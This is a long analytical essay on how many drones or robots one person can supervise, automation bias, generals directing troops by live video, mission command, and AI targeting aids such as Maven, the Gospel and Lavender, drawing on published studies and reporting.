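The autopilot made a bigger difference than the second drone. Pilots who had it found more bunkers with two drones than pilots who steered by hand found with one. This was partly because the autopilot kept the drones on a straight line over the bunkers, while pilots steering by hand sometimes missed them. But even among bunkers that appeared on screen, pilots with two drones found 79 per cent on autopilot and 52 per cent by hand. Modern drones mostly fly themselves, so the autopilot results are the better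 guide today. In all three groups, though, nobody fired a weapon or came under fire.

An operator with time to spare can take on another machine with little loss in performance, but the loss is greater when the operator is already busy. Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre had 24 people at the US Air Force Academy monitor three simulated drones and then five, and the participants performed significantly worse with five. An earlier study had found little difference between two and four.

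### A formula for how many machines one person can handle

Researchers estimate the limit from two times. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long a person can leave it alone before its performance drops too far. The interaction time is how long the person then needs to put it right. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used such times to calculate how many robots one person can operate:

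number of machines = time alone / time of attention + 1

Suppose each robot can run alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. While one robot runs alone, the operator has time to attend to three others, so one operator can handle 60 / 20 + 1 = 4 robots.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a machine spends waiting for help:

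number of machines = time alone / (time of attention + waiting time) + 1

With 10 seconds of waiting, the operator in the example can handle 60 / (20 + 10) + 1 = 3 machines. A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another or has not noticed that it needs help.

The Army's plan gave two people ten robots, or five each if they split them equally. By the same formula, a robot that needs 20 seconds of attention would then have to run alone for 80 seconds, or for two minutes if it also waited 10 seconds for its operator each time. That is fairly easy on open ground but much harder in a street full of rubble and people. In the simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, one person controlled anywhere from one to eight ground vehicles, so five was possible for some tasks. The Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems, the programme behind the plan, in 2009.

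Cummings and Mitchell meant their result as an upper limit. In the example, four robots that each need 20 seconds in every 80 keep the operator busy all the time, but earlier research they cite found that people perform significantly worse once they are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Two robots would take up 50 per cent of this operator's time and three would take up 75, so by that standard the limit is two.

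The upper limit is not strict, however. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* examined robots surveying an area and found that the largest workable team was always at least as big as the basic formula predicts. It also found that the result depends on how much the times vary and on which robot the operator helps next. A good rule for choosing the next robot let the team cover much more ground than helping robots in the order their requests arrived. These were simulations, and a tired person may not follow the best rule.

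Surprise is a bigger problem for the formula, because it uses averages and emergencies in battle are not evenly spaced. If an ambush stops four robots at once and each needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention, the last one waits a minute for help. The formula also assumes that the machines are identical and have separate jobs, and it does not account for danger to the operator.

The formula is least suited to decisions to fire. It treats shorter interactions as better because they let an operator handle more machines, which makes sense when the operator is freeing a robot from a ditch. If the operator spends the 20 seconds deciding whether to kill someone, cutting that time to 10 seconds raises the number of machines from four to seven, but also halves the time for spotting a mistake.

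### Four simulated drones that could fire

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting time in an experiment with 12 people, nine of them officers or officer cadets. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves. The operator changed their routes when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, armed and fired the weapons. After up to two hours of training, everyone supervised a quiet half-hour mission and a busy one.

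The experimenters gave each person one of four kinds of help:

1. a table of the times at which each drone had to act;
2. the same information as a coloured timeline;
3. the timeline, with warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them;
4. the timeline, with a computer that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Accounting for waiting cut the predicted number of drones by 36 per cent even in the last version, which put the human on the loop and should have nearly eliminated waiting. In the other versions, it cut the number by up to 67 per cent.

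Problems that operators had not noticed accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting in quiet missions and 72 per cent in busy ones. Typically, an operator forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a danger zone. This matches the Illinois result, in which pilots with two drones inspected targets as well as before but found fewer of them. Cummings and Mitchell also point out that people can lose track of a situation because too little is happening, which was the risk for the C-RAM operator whose alarm went off after months of quiet.

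With only three people for each kind of help, the ranking of the four versions is uncertain. The computer fired when an armed drone was at its assigned target within the allotted time, and the operator had to judge whether firing was appropriate. The experiment measured delays, not whether people vetoed the right shots, so it cannot show how well they made that judgment.

### One commander and a hundred robots

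DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried far larger numbers in its OFFSET programme, which aimed to give small infantry units swarms of air and ground robots for fighting in cities. The last of six field experiments took place at Fort Campbell in Tennessee, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* reports that one person there, wearing a virtual-reality headset, directed 130 robots as they scouted mock buildings.

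*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) examines the commander's workload in the final exercise and answers its title question with an unqualified yes. The researchers estimated workload from five components and found that it "frequently" crossed the overload threshold, although the commander completed the missions. The study probably covers the same event as the magazine article, so the two should not count as separate successes.

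According to IEEE Spectrum, a later paper on the programme found that commanders were overloaded only 3 per cent of the time in one particularly hard exercise lasting several days. This is compatible with the earlier finding if the overloads were frequent but short. Three per cent of an hour is 108 seconds, which could be six spells of 18 seconds. Such spells may not matter much for a swarm that only scouts, but they matter a great deal if the robots are armed and one of them finds a family in a building during those 18 seconds.

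The commanders could handle so many robots because they did not supervise them one by one. The formula implies that a person who gives each of 100 robots 20 seconds of attention needs robots that can run alone for 33 minutes. Julie Adams, one of the researchers, told Oregon State University that the commander instead chose a "play", as a quarterback does in American football, and made small adjustments to it. Software steered the individual robots. An engineer from Raytheon BBN, whose swarm had 130 robots, told Popular Science that its operator dealt with them "as a collective, not as individuals".

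In these trials, the person therefore decided what the swarm should do, such as which buildings to scout. That is a real command role, closer to a platoon leader's than a drone pilot's, but it is very different from looking at what each robot has found and deciding whether to attack it. Drone light shows involve even more machines, but they are easier because the routes are fixed beforehand and nobody is trying to disrupt them.

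A guest commentary for RUSI, the British defence think tank, argues that NATO countries need this model because they may not have enough people or training capacity to give every machine its own operator. In its version, the operator sets objectives and coordinates several machines instead of flying each one. The manpower argument is strong, and the DARPA trials support the claim that one person can direct the movement of many robots. The commentary also describes a problem that a single exercise would not reveal. Updates to sensors and radios can arrive every six to 12 weeks, so operators who are already busy have to keep learning new equipment.

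### Whether people follow bad advice

Supervision can also fail through automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this bias in a military setting, a survey of about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They practised five times and learned after each try whether they had been right. In ten further rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft that was partly or wholly obscured. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers told participants that the advice came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and that this adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing. They made the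 advice right or wrong at random.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Since there were only two possible answers and the advice was random, it should have differed from their first answer about half the time. If they changed their answer only when the advice differed, they did so in about 46 per cent of those cases (23 / 50).

Participants deferred a lot, but not all of it was bias, because switching can correct a mistake as well as cause one. They had got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, little better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

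Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in who switched. Among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, the predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent. It rose to 25 per cent for people who knew a little and fell to 16 per cent for those who knew most. The researchers explain this by overconfidence, arguing that people with a little knowledge think they understand AI but don't know where it goes wrong. The pattern is consistent with that explanation but can't confirm it, because switching less is better only if the advice is bad. The people at the top of the scale were not necessarily experts, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

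People deferred to human advisers too. They switched more often for a human than for an algorithm when the survey described the adviser as well tested, but more often for an algorithm when it described the adviser as still in testing. The air-warfare adviser on the Vincennes, who trusted reliable colleagues over his own console, would not have been unusual in this sample.

The survey is better evidence about the general public than about soldiers, who train for such tasks and face consequences if they are wrong. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the task is simple enough for the public to stand in for junior personnel. The survey also didn't test a real AI system, since the experimenters had set the "AI algorithm" advice beforehand. Current AI systems can produce fluent arguments for their answers, which may make people more or less willing to accept those answers.

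In research on equipment that the Navy was about to use, Cummings tested a simple decision aid for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles. She found that more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance, and she also found a potential for automation bias.

### Which remedies helped

In the Illinois experiment, pilots controlling two drones noticed 98 per cent of the faults if they heard a sound alarm, compared with 73 per cent if they had to watch the gauges. But the alarms did not help them find bunkers. An alarm can only draw attention to what the software detects, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have needed a warning that the software itself was wrong.

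Incentives may help too. In an earlier version of the experiment, pilots often missed alarms while inspecting a target. When Wickens and colleagues offered small cash prizes, this problem largely disappeared. These were separate experiments, so something else may have changed, but the difference suggests that people partly choose to shut out everything except the task in front of them.

Computer suggestions backfired in the experiment by Cummings and Mitchell. People who received warnings and proposed schedule changes spent so much time perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. In busy missions, problems waited longer to be handled than they did for people with the plain timeline. The 30-second delay before automatic firing worked better because it gave people a chance to step in, but they still overlooked other problems.

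In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, describing the AI as extensively tested rather than still in testing raised the rate of switching by only about 1.7 percentage points. But that label described the AI in general. A system that showed its uncertainty about a particular aircraft would give people more information for judging its advice.

People who knew most about AI switched less often, but this does not show that training helps, because Horowitz and Kahn did not train anyone and people who choose to learn about AI may differ in other ways. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from aviation that a system's interface design contributes to automation bias even in highly trained pilots. The content of the training also matters, since the Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust the system.

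### Moving machines and judging attacks

The experiments indicate that one person can direct the movements of many machines if software handles the details and the machines can wait safely for help. Judging attacks for many machines is much harder, because the person has to work out who is there each time.

Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to judge an attack, far less than the three hours that people spent watching the convoy in Uruzgan. The operator can then judge at most three attacks a minute, or two if the 70 per cent limit applies, whether the swarm has ten robots or 100. If 100 robots each find a possible target at the same moment, judging them all takes 33 minutes at the faster rate. If each robot fires unless the operator vetoes its attack within 30 seconds, the operator could examine only one target properly before the other 99 robots fired.

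Better autopilots would not change this, because they save time on steering. Software that identifies targets could shorten each decision, but the operator would then have to judge the software's answer, and may know too little about the target to do so. *Two Chapters of Technical Report* (Draper, Reising and Taylor, 2006), written for a NATO group of seven countries, advises against high levels of automation in command and control because programmers fix a decision aid's rules in advance, so the aid may fail in a situation they did not foresee. The paper recommends high automation for rigid tasks with a low risk of failure, which fits flying a set route much better than deciding whether the people in a building are soldiers.

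## Generals who directed troops by live video

The experiments on supervision put one person in charge of many machines. Drone video has also produced the reverse, where many senior officers watch one machine and the few soldiers below it. A rule that keeps a human in the loop does not specify which human. The satellite link that lets a pilot in Nevada fly a drone over Iraq also lets a general make a captain's decisions, and Singer calls an officer who does this a *tactical general*. No machine gains authority in these cases, but the general must choose which decisions to leave to the people closer to the fight, much as a commander with an autonomous weapon must choose which to leave to the machine.

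### The general who chose the bomb

In 2007 a four-star general told Singer that he had spent two hours at his headquarters watching video from a Predator. He saw two insurgent leaders slip into a compound of houses, and then other insurgents openly carrying weapons in and out. He decided the compound was a legitimate target, ordered the strike and chose the size of the bomb.

The general therefore identified the target, decided to attack and picked the weapon, and his pilots dropped it. It is unclear who first found the two leaders. He could have called off the attack at any time in those two hours, while the officers below him could only have objected.

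He was patient and in no danger, as people had hoped remote commanders would be, but his reasoning was incomplete. He thought any civilians in the houses must have known that fighters were using the buildings. Knowing this does not make civilians lawful targets, and the duty of proportionality still covers them. He may have chosen a small bomb to spare them, but Singer does not give the bomb's size or the number of dead.

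General Tommy Franks ran the war in Afghanistan from Tampa, Florida. *From Fog to Friction* (Snodgrass, 2012), a Naval War College paper, retells a story from his memoir in which he spent hours watching live video of insurgents in a car, then personally arranged for two F/A-18s to attack it with 500-pound bombs.

In another case, a special operations captain in Iraq was hunting an insurgent who had escaped from a raid, while a brigadier general four levels above him watched live video from a Predator drone in Baghdad. The general radioed orders on where to put the unit and even individual men. He may well have seen things from above that the captain could not, but he could have passed them on and let the captain, who knew the ground, place his own soldiers.

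### A rescue directed from Oman

The best-documented case comes from Operation Anaconda, an American attack on al-Qaeda and Taliban fighters in Afghanistan's Shah-i-Kot valley in March 2002. Predator drones sent live video of the battle to command centres around the world. According to a press report reposted in Techdirt's *Beaming The Battlefield Home* (2002), soldiers in the battle said the video gave them little useful information and encouraged higher staffs to micromanage. Major General Franklin Hagenbeck, who commanded the American ground troops, recalled that distant staffs phoned his own during the fighting with suggestions and questions, some of them for their generals' morning briefings.

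On 4 March the video changed who was in command. Al-Qaeda fighters on Takur Ghar mountain hit a helicopter that was landing a reconnaissance team, and a Navy SEAL, Petty Officer Roberts, fell out. In *Pitfalls Of Technology* (2003), Andrew Milani, an Army colonel who climbed the mountain three weeks after the battle, reconstructed what followed from interviews, logs, video and forensic evidence.

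The officer in charge of the reconnaissance teams was in a vehicle within sight of Takur Ghar. He had radio contact with the key units and had worked out that Roberts was the only American on top. His superior, who commanded the special operations task force, still gave control of the rescue to a staff in Oman, more than a thousand miles away. That staff could also call on aircraft and other support, but Milani found that the commander chose it mainly because it had access to the Predator's video.

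The staff in Oman had to send its orders mostly by satellite radio, which often cut out. The staff told a rescue force of Rangers not to land where al-Qaeda had already hit two helicopters. The crews either never received the instruction or misunderstood it, and the first of the Rangers' helicopters flew to the same spot. Al-Qaeda fighters shot it down, and five of the men aboard died on the mountain.

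Milani argues that the officer in the vehicle would have insisted on a different landing place and could have said so over a more reliable short-range radio. The task force commander later concluded that he should probably have left the officer in control. This is a judgment about what would have happened, however, and some of the confusion started before the handover. American intelligence had also missed the fighters on the mountain.

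The video also misled people about what they were watching. The Predator flew more than a mile above the summit, and Milani compares its night-time picture to 20/200 eyesight, which means having to stand 20 feet away to read what others can read at 200. Some viewers were sure they saw Roberts manoeuvring against the enemy and storming a bunker, and an officer told this story at his memorial service. Hagenbeck thought he saw three men capture and execute him. The forensic evidence showed that Roberts had died before the firefight, and that the man attacking the bunker was an al-Qaeda fighter wearing trousers from Roberts's rucksack. Even after weeks of study, Milani could not tell who was shooting at whom in one 15-minute stretch that the drone had filmed in full.

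Singer describes another case from Anaconda in which commanders watched al-Qaeda fighters cross a mountain and took them for Americans, because their plan had put Americans there. Like the Predator crew over Uruzgan, they interpreted an unclear picture according to what they expected to see.

The same technology also helped the men trapped on the mountain. In *Roberts Ridge*, a video for the Air Force, Thompson (2018) credits a Predator crew with giving them close air support. That help does not mean the aircraft's video was a good reason to take command away from an officer near the mountain.

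### The fight that was missing from the map

A year later Franks commanded the invasion of Iraq with the help of Blue Force Tracker, an electronic map of American units and the Iraqi units facing them. Singer takes his account from *Cobra II*, a history of the invasion by Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor. Early in the war, Franks saw no Iraqi units on the map near parts of V Corps, the Army force advancing on Baghdad. He concluded that those American troops were idle and furiously rebuked his land commander. In fact the troops were fighting the Saddam Fedayeen, paramilitaries who moved in groups too small to have symbols on the map.

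The map may not have been the only reason for Franks's anger. According to a press report reposted on the website OODA Loop (2006), Lieutenant General William Wallace, the head of V Corps, told two reporters that he needed to delay the advance to deal with the Fedayeen. Soon afterwards, Franks threatened to dismiss him. Franks could therefore have learned about the fight from the press, and the quarrel may have been partly about whether the fight justified a delay.

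The corps had also actually slowed down. Government Executive's *March on Baghdad brings mix of power, flexibility* (2003) describes a two-day sandstorm, followed by several days in which V Corps "probed and feinted and resupplied" before its next big attack. An observer could correctly see from the map that the corps was moving little, but the symbols did not show why.

Headquarters knew much more about its own side than about the enemy. MIT Technology Review reports that the tracker reliably showed commanders where friendly units were, while troops complained of "terrible situational awareness." According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command*, the general leading the 3rd Infantry Division was 24 hours ahead of what V Corps and Central Command knew. An empty patch on such a map can mean that no enemy is there or that nobody has reported one, and Franks seems to have assumed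 that no enemy was there.

### Why decisions move upwards

Commanders interfered from a distance long before drones. Defense One's *The Army Wants to Let Troops off the 'Digital Leash'* mentions Prussian generals who complained about telegrams from headquarters. In 1975, during the rescue of the crew of the cargo ship *Mayaguez*, the American commander on the scene received so much advice from Washington that he turned off his radios. These distant superiors relied on reports from the people at the scene. But with a Predator, a general sees what its operator sees at the same moment, so he may feel no need to ask for a report, and his order arrives in time to change the outcome.

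A general who can direct a strike by live video has a good reason to do so, because he will have to answer for it if it goes wrong. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in the 1999 Kosovo war, bypassed two senior subordinates and matched weapons to particular targets himself. Snodgrass quotes Clark's explanation that he expected to bear the responsibility for success or failure. Singer adds that generals also step in because they have spent their careers preparing for battle, often remember their years in the field as their best, and do not want to miss the fighting.

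Junior officers can also pass decisions up to their superiors. Defense One points out that they can now ask headquarters for instructions at any time, whereas they once had to work things out alone.

A detailed picture of one place can mislead commanders into thinking they understand the whole battle. Major Louis Bello, who coordinated artillery and air support in Anaconda, warned that commanders "neglect what you can't see," which is often more important. More viewers do not solve this. Geographical Imaginations notes that the extra screeners who watched the Uruzgan convoy still had only the drone's narrow field of view.

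### What it costs, and how much Singer's witnesses prove

The four-star general's own work went undone while he did a junior officer's job. In *The Rise of the Tactical General*, Singer (2009) observes that a general can do the work of captains, but captains lack the authority and experience to do his. Time also limits this kind of command, since a general who spends two hours on each target can judge only six in 12 hours, even if he does nothing else.

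When several generals intervene, their orders can conflict. A Marine officer in Afghanistan told Singer that one commander ordered him to seize a town 50 miles away, another to seize only the road outside it, and a third to only patrol within five miles of his base. He took the town. He had fought in the 1991 Gulf War and felt confident enough to risk his career, which a younger officer might not have done.

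Approval from above also takes time, and four of Singer's interviewees complained of a "Mother, may I?" syndrome. In his most alarming example, an Air Force officer reported that information that could have saved lives sat in somebody's e-mail queue for six hours. The delay may have been due to ordinary overload, since Singer doesn't say that a general had insisted on seeing the information.

The last problem would take years to appear. A former Predator squadron commander worried that lieutenants would learn to assume the people watching the screens knew better, and would eventually become colonels or generals without ever having made the hard decisions themselves. The prediction is plausible, but Singer had no evidence yet that it had come true.

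Much of this testimony is anonymous, including the four-star general's. Anonymity lets serving officers criticise their superiors, and the general told his story proudly and without prompting, so he had no obvious reason to invent it. But nobody can look up the strike to check whether he was right about the compound. The testimony makes it very likely that senior officers sometimes intervened like this and that subordinates resented it, but it can't show how often this happened. Nor can it show whether the interventions did more harm than good, because people rarely complain about an order that saved them. Singer gives no count to support his claim that such cases were becoming "more and more" frequent.

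Some of Singer's evidence is easier to check. He credits the captain's story to Andrew Exum, a former Army officer, in his notes, and his material on Franks and Anaconda comes from published work. Snodgrass repeats several of Singer's anecdotes, so he adds independent evidence only where he draws on other sources, such as the memoirs of Franks and Clark. Milani's study is much stronger evidence than any of the interviews, but it covers only one night.

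### Leading by task

Singer recommends "enlightened control", which means giving officers closer to the scene just enough guidance to decide well for themselves. He traces it to the Prussian generals of the 19th century, who distinguished *Führen durch Auftrag*, leading by task, from *Führen durch Befehl*, leading by orders. A general who leads by task states the objective and lets his officers work out how to reach it. Before the invasion of Schleswig in 1864, the Prussian commander supposedly told his officers only that he wanted to sleep in the enemy's capital within the week. Singer treats the story with caution and thinks the order too short for a modern war. His more practical model is George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff in the Second World War, who set broad goals and had his staff write plans simple enough for a lieutenant to carry out.

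The US Army already has a doctrine of this kind, called mission command. *Eliminating Micromanagement and Embracing a Mission Command Culture* (DeLeon, 2021) says that the Army adopted it to build a culture like that of the German army between the world wars, and that tolerance of micromanagement has been a main obstacle. The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) also argues that command has become increasingly detailed, contrary to the doctrine. General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the service had become "overly centralized, overly bureaucratic, and overly risk averse."

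Telling generals to show restraint has evidently not been enough. Snodgrass suggests a network that, by default, shows each officer only the level of detail that suits his job and requires him to take a deliberate step to see more. This has a precedent in the Kosovo war, when Predator video distracted people in the Pentagon so much that somebody switched it off everywhere except the watch floor.

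### The case for more intervention

In *The Micromanagement Myth and Mission Command* (2020), Christopher Lamb of the National Defense University reviews civilian oversight of American military operations since the Second World War. He concludes that too little oversight has done far more damage than too much, and he thinks American leaders have learned the wrong lesson. He counts the 1993 intervention in Somalia, which others cite as a warning against micromanagement, as a case of neglect.

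He argues mainly against the belief that presidents and their civilian officials meddle too much, but he extends the argument to generals. In Iraq and Afghanistan, he says, some brigades found tactics that clearly worked, but senior officers were reluctant to impose them on the others. He cites an Army study of its brigades in Iraq, which concluded that successful tactics had not spread as they should have. This is a serious objection to leading by task. A brigade commander sees mainly his own area, so only someone above him can compare brigades and notice that one is failing where its neighbour succeeds. If that superior holds back out of respect for the commander's judgment, soldiers and civilians suffer.

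Preventing civilian casualties may be another reason for control from above. *Micromanagement or Abdication* (Saideman, 2017) discusses an article by the analyst Micah Zenko, who noted that decisions about how much force to use had moved from the White House and the Pentagon to lower-level commanders, while American strikes were killing more civilians. Heavier fighting could explain some of that increase. But in Uruzgan, too, a senior officer at Kandahar might have saved the people in the convoy by intervening.

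Lamb thinks a leader should override a subordinate only when he can see from his wider view that the larger mission is at risk, not because he once did the subordinate's job. By that standard, spreading a successful tactic among brigades is good oversight, but a general shouldn't position a captain's soldiers unless he can see some danger to the wider operation.

The rule is sensible, but commanders can find it hard to apply to themselves. The task force commander at Takur Ghar believed that his staff had the wider view, and so, presumably, did Franks when he looked at the map. A commander applying Lamb's test also needs to consider what the subordinate knows that does not appear on the screen. Hill and Niemi (2017) make a related complaint about doctrine in *The Trouble with Mission Command*. They say it starts with a preference for decentralised decisions and gives officers no tools for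 working out which level of command should have control.

Singer and Lamb can both be right, because the same generals can neglect their own job while doing somebody else's. Snodgrass quotes the strategist Thomas Mahnken on the "odd mixture of disengagement and micromanagement" at the top. Anaconda fits this description. *The Echoes of Anaconda*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, finds three major flaws in the final plan and reports that Franks approved it by video conference, with the words "Love it", two days before the operation was originally due to start. A lecture in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Wings & Things Guest Lecture Series* blames the Pentagon and Central Command for a "hopelessly confused" command structure. Fixing the plan and the command structure was work for senior leaders, and it would probably have helped the troops more than phone calls during the battle.

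### Headquarters that give themselves away

In Iraq and Afghanistan, American generals could talk to their troops all day because the enemy had little means of jamming or locating their transmissions. In Ukraine, both armies can jam and locate transmissions. About 18 months into the full-scale war, Jan Kallberg, a former scientist at the Army Cyber Institute, argued in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that commanders who micromanage by radio and video reveal their command posts and get killed there. He wants officers to explain their intent beforehand and then transmit as little as possible.

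Kallberg cites a list of Russian officers killed in Ukraine: six generals, 72 colonels, 176 lieutenant colonels and 349 majors. He says most of them died when the Ukrainians found and destroyed their command posts. The list doesn't show how many of these 603 senior officers died because of their own transmissions, since drones, vehicle traffic or the heat of generators can also give away a headquarters.

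He goes too far in declaring the age of the all-seeing commander over. A headquarters reveals less about its location by watching video than by sending a stream of orders, and it can run a cable to an antenna some distance away. The evidence from Ukraine supports the narrower conclusion that an army takes a large risk if it needs constant contact to function. Officers would also need to practice working without the link before it fails. Snodgrass reports that commanders tend to freeze and doubt their decisions when they lose information they are used to having, and he recommends exercises in which the network breaks down.

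### Delegating to a captain and to a machine

A general can approve each of a captain's decisions, watch and step in, or set a task and leave him to it. These options closely match having a human in, on or out of the loop, and involve similar trade-offs. Approval takes time, a supervisor may misread what he sees, and if the link breaks, whoever is at the far end must decide. In DARPA's trials, a commander who chose a "play" for a swarm was in a sense setting it a task in the same way.

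The comparison between a captain and a weapon fails because the captain can infer the purpose of an order. If his general says he wants to sleep in the enemy's capital within the week, the captain understands without being told that the general wants to win the war and that burning the city down would not help. He can also misunderstand, and Singer notes that armies have lost battles that way, but he can ask what the general meant. A weapon that applies a fixed definition of a target cannot check whether that definition serves the general's purpose.

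A captain can also object, even in situations nobody foresaw. Engineers can program a machine to hold fire, as they did with C-RAM, but only under conditions they have foreseen. Subordinates' doubts did not save the Iranian airliner or the crowd at Kunduz, but they gave the commanders a chance to reconsider.

People can also be reprimanded, as some were after Uruzgan, which gives them a reason to be careful that a missile battery doesn't have. If a machine makes the decision, the blame has to fall on the people who designed it, bought it or switched it on, and they may have done so years earlier or many miles away. A general who already intervenes because he will have to answer for the result has even more reason to control a machine closely.

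A lieutenant gets no practice at making hard decisions, whether a general or software makes them all. A general can at least hand decisions back when the lieutenant is ready, but if an army automates a role for 20 years, it may have no colonels left who learned to do it.

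## AI systems that help choose targets and draft plans

In 2009, Singer thought machines might take over some of the work of planning a campaign, as well as fighting. He asked which command roles to leave to people when he discussed a commander's staff, who gather intelligence, draft plans and list targets. Software that helps with this work is called a decision aid. It doesn't fire weapons itself, but it can affect whom they hit.

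### The decision aids of 2009

Singer described two DARPA programmes. Integrated Battle Command let officers change part of a plan and see the possible effects, including indirect ones that a person would find hard to calculate. DARPA then wanted to build an AI that could plan a whole campaign. The other programme, Real-Time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision Making, searched a database of an enemy's past actions to estimate the enemy's goals. Singer also mentioned an Israeli system that advised commanders but could take over when more targets came in than a person could handle.

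The developers argued that computers are faster than people and lack their cognitive biases. An Air Force officer who planned strikes in the Middle East told Singer that he received a three-inch folder of intelligence every morning and could only skim it before assigning missions. People in that position tend to give too much weight to what they read first and to settle for a good-enough answer. Singer added that emotions and body chemistry affect leaders' choices, but his examples, such as the supposedly high testosterone of Generals Custer and Patton, are guesses because nobody tested these men.

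The better argument for using AI to help choose targets is that a program can read the whole target folder, so it doesn't miss information by skipping pages. This does not correct errors in the folder itself.

Singer doubted that war can be calculated like chess, because war has no finite set of moves. That objection has weakened a little, because programs have since beaten leading players at poker and the video game *StarCraft*, where players cannot see everything and have too many options to list. But those games have a score that defines winning, while in war people have to decide what counts as winning and what they will accept to get it.

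Military headquarters had the Maven Smart System before they had any software for planning campaigns. The system grew out of Project Maven, the drone-imagery programme that the Pentagon founded in 2017, and all US combatant commands now use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Planning functions came later. Palantir, which builds the system, showed an AI assistant proposing courses of action in a 2023 demonstration, but CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes this as an illustration of planned features. A former Maven official has since said that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action, a use close to what DARPA wanted.

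### How Maven turns data into a strike

The system first puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces on one map. US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition software then searches the pictures and draws a yellow box around anything that looks like a target.

A user who wants to pursue a detection moves it into a targeting workflow. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, who demonstrated this step with the words "left click, right click, left click". The software then uses measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could attack. The user picks one, and the system passes the request up the chain of command for approval. After the attack, the system stores the damage assessment.

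Public evidence on how long people spend at each step is patchy. The best figure for the approval step comes from the journalist Katrina Manson, who reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that a targeting officer could sign off on up to 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. In Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, she recalls seeing a demonstration at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Evidence on the preparation of target lists comes from a Bloomberg investigation of the war with Iran, also published as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

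| Step | What the software does | What a person does | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining data | Puts all sources on one map | Chooses what to look at | Once took up 97% of analysts' time, by one estimate |
| Detecting | Marks possible targets | Accepts or rejects the label | No reliable public figure |
| Listing targets | Sorts candidates and gathers what is known about them | Checks that they are lawful and serve the plan | Much of it took several minutes before the Iran war, and hours in earlier conflicts |
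| Matching weapons | Ranks the available options | Picks one | No reliable public figure |
| Approving | Passes on the request and records the answer | Approves or refuses | 45 seconds a target at the fastest rate, and two minutes without Maven |
| Attacking | Sends the order and displays images afterwards | Fires the weapon and judges the damage | Depends on the weapon |

By design, people still take every step that commits the force to an attack, but the software selects what they look at and sets the order.

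The 97 per cent is an estimate by Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, of the share of their time that analysts used to spend gathering data rather than analysing it. On that estimate, a target that took 100 minutes got three minutes of analysis. Software that eliminated the other 97 minutes would make the work 33 times faster without shortening the analysis. This supports CSIS's claim that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor". But the claim holds only if headquarters protect those three minutes when the number of targets goes up, and the officer who went from two minutes to 45 seconds was approving targets, not collecting data.

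Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in a series of exercises. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The result is impressive, but it compares an exercise with a war and measures efficiency, not how often the targets were the right ones. Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. At that rate, 20 people sharing the work equally would have 72 seconds for each decision, and a single commander approving them all would have 3.6 seconds.

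Accuracy has received much less publicity. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises earlier Bloomberg reporting, says Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures are at least two years old, and the software has probably improved. Probasco reports that soldiers also saw its performance drop when the weather changed, and that the developers could then adjust it. The soldiers noticed because they knew what the pictures should have shown. In 2026 the U.S. Army was preparing a standard eight-hour course for Maven operators, which is long enough to teach them how to use the software but probably not how to recognise its mistakes.

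### Gaza

Israel used AI to propose targets on a large scale before the United States did. One system, called the Gospel, recommends buildings and other sites to attack, and an analyst reviews the recommendations. Official statements have mainly been about speed. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that his forces had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine had produced 100 in a day.

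The most serious claims come from the press. Yuval Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. They said that:

- Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war;
- officers knew from a sample check that about 10 per cent of the markings were wrong;
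- one officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man;
- for each junior militant, the military at times accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians.

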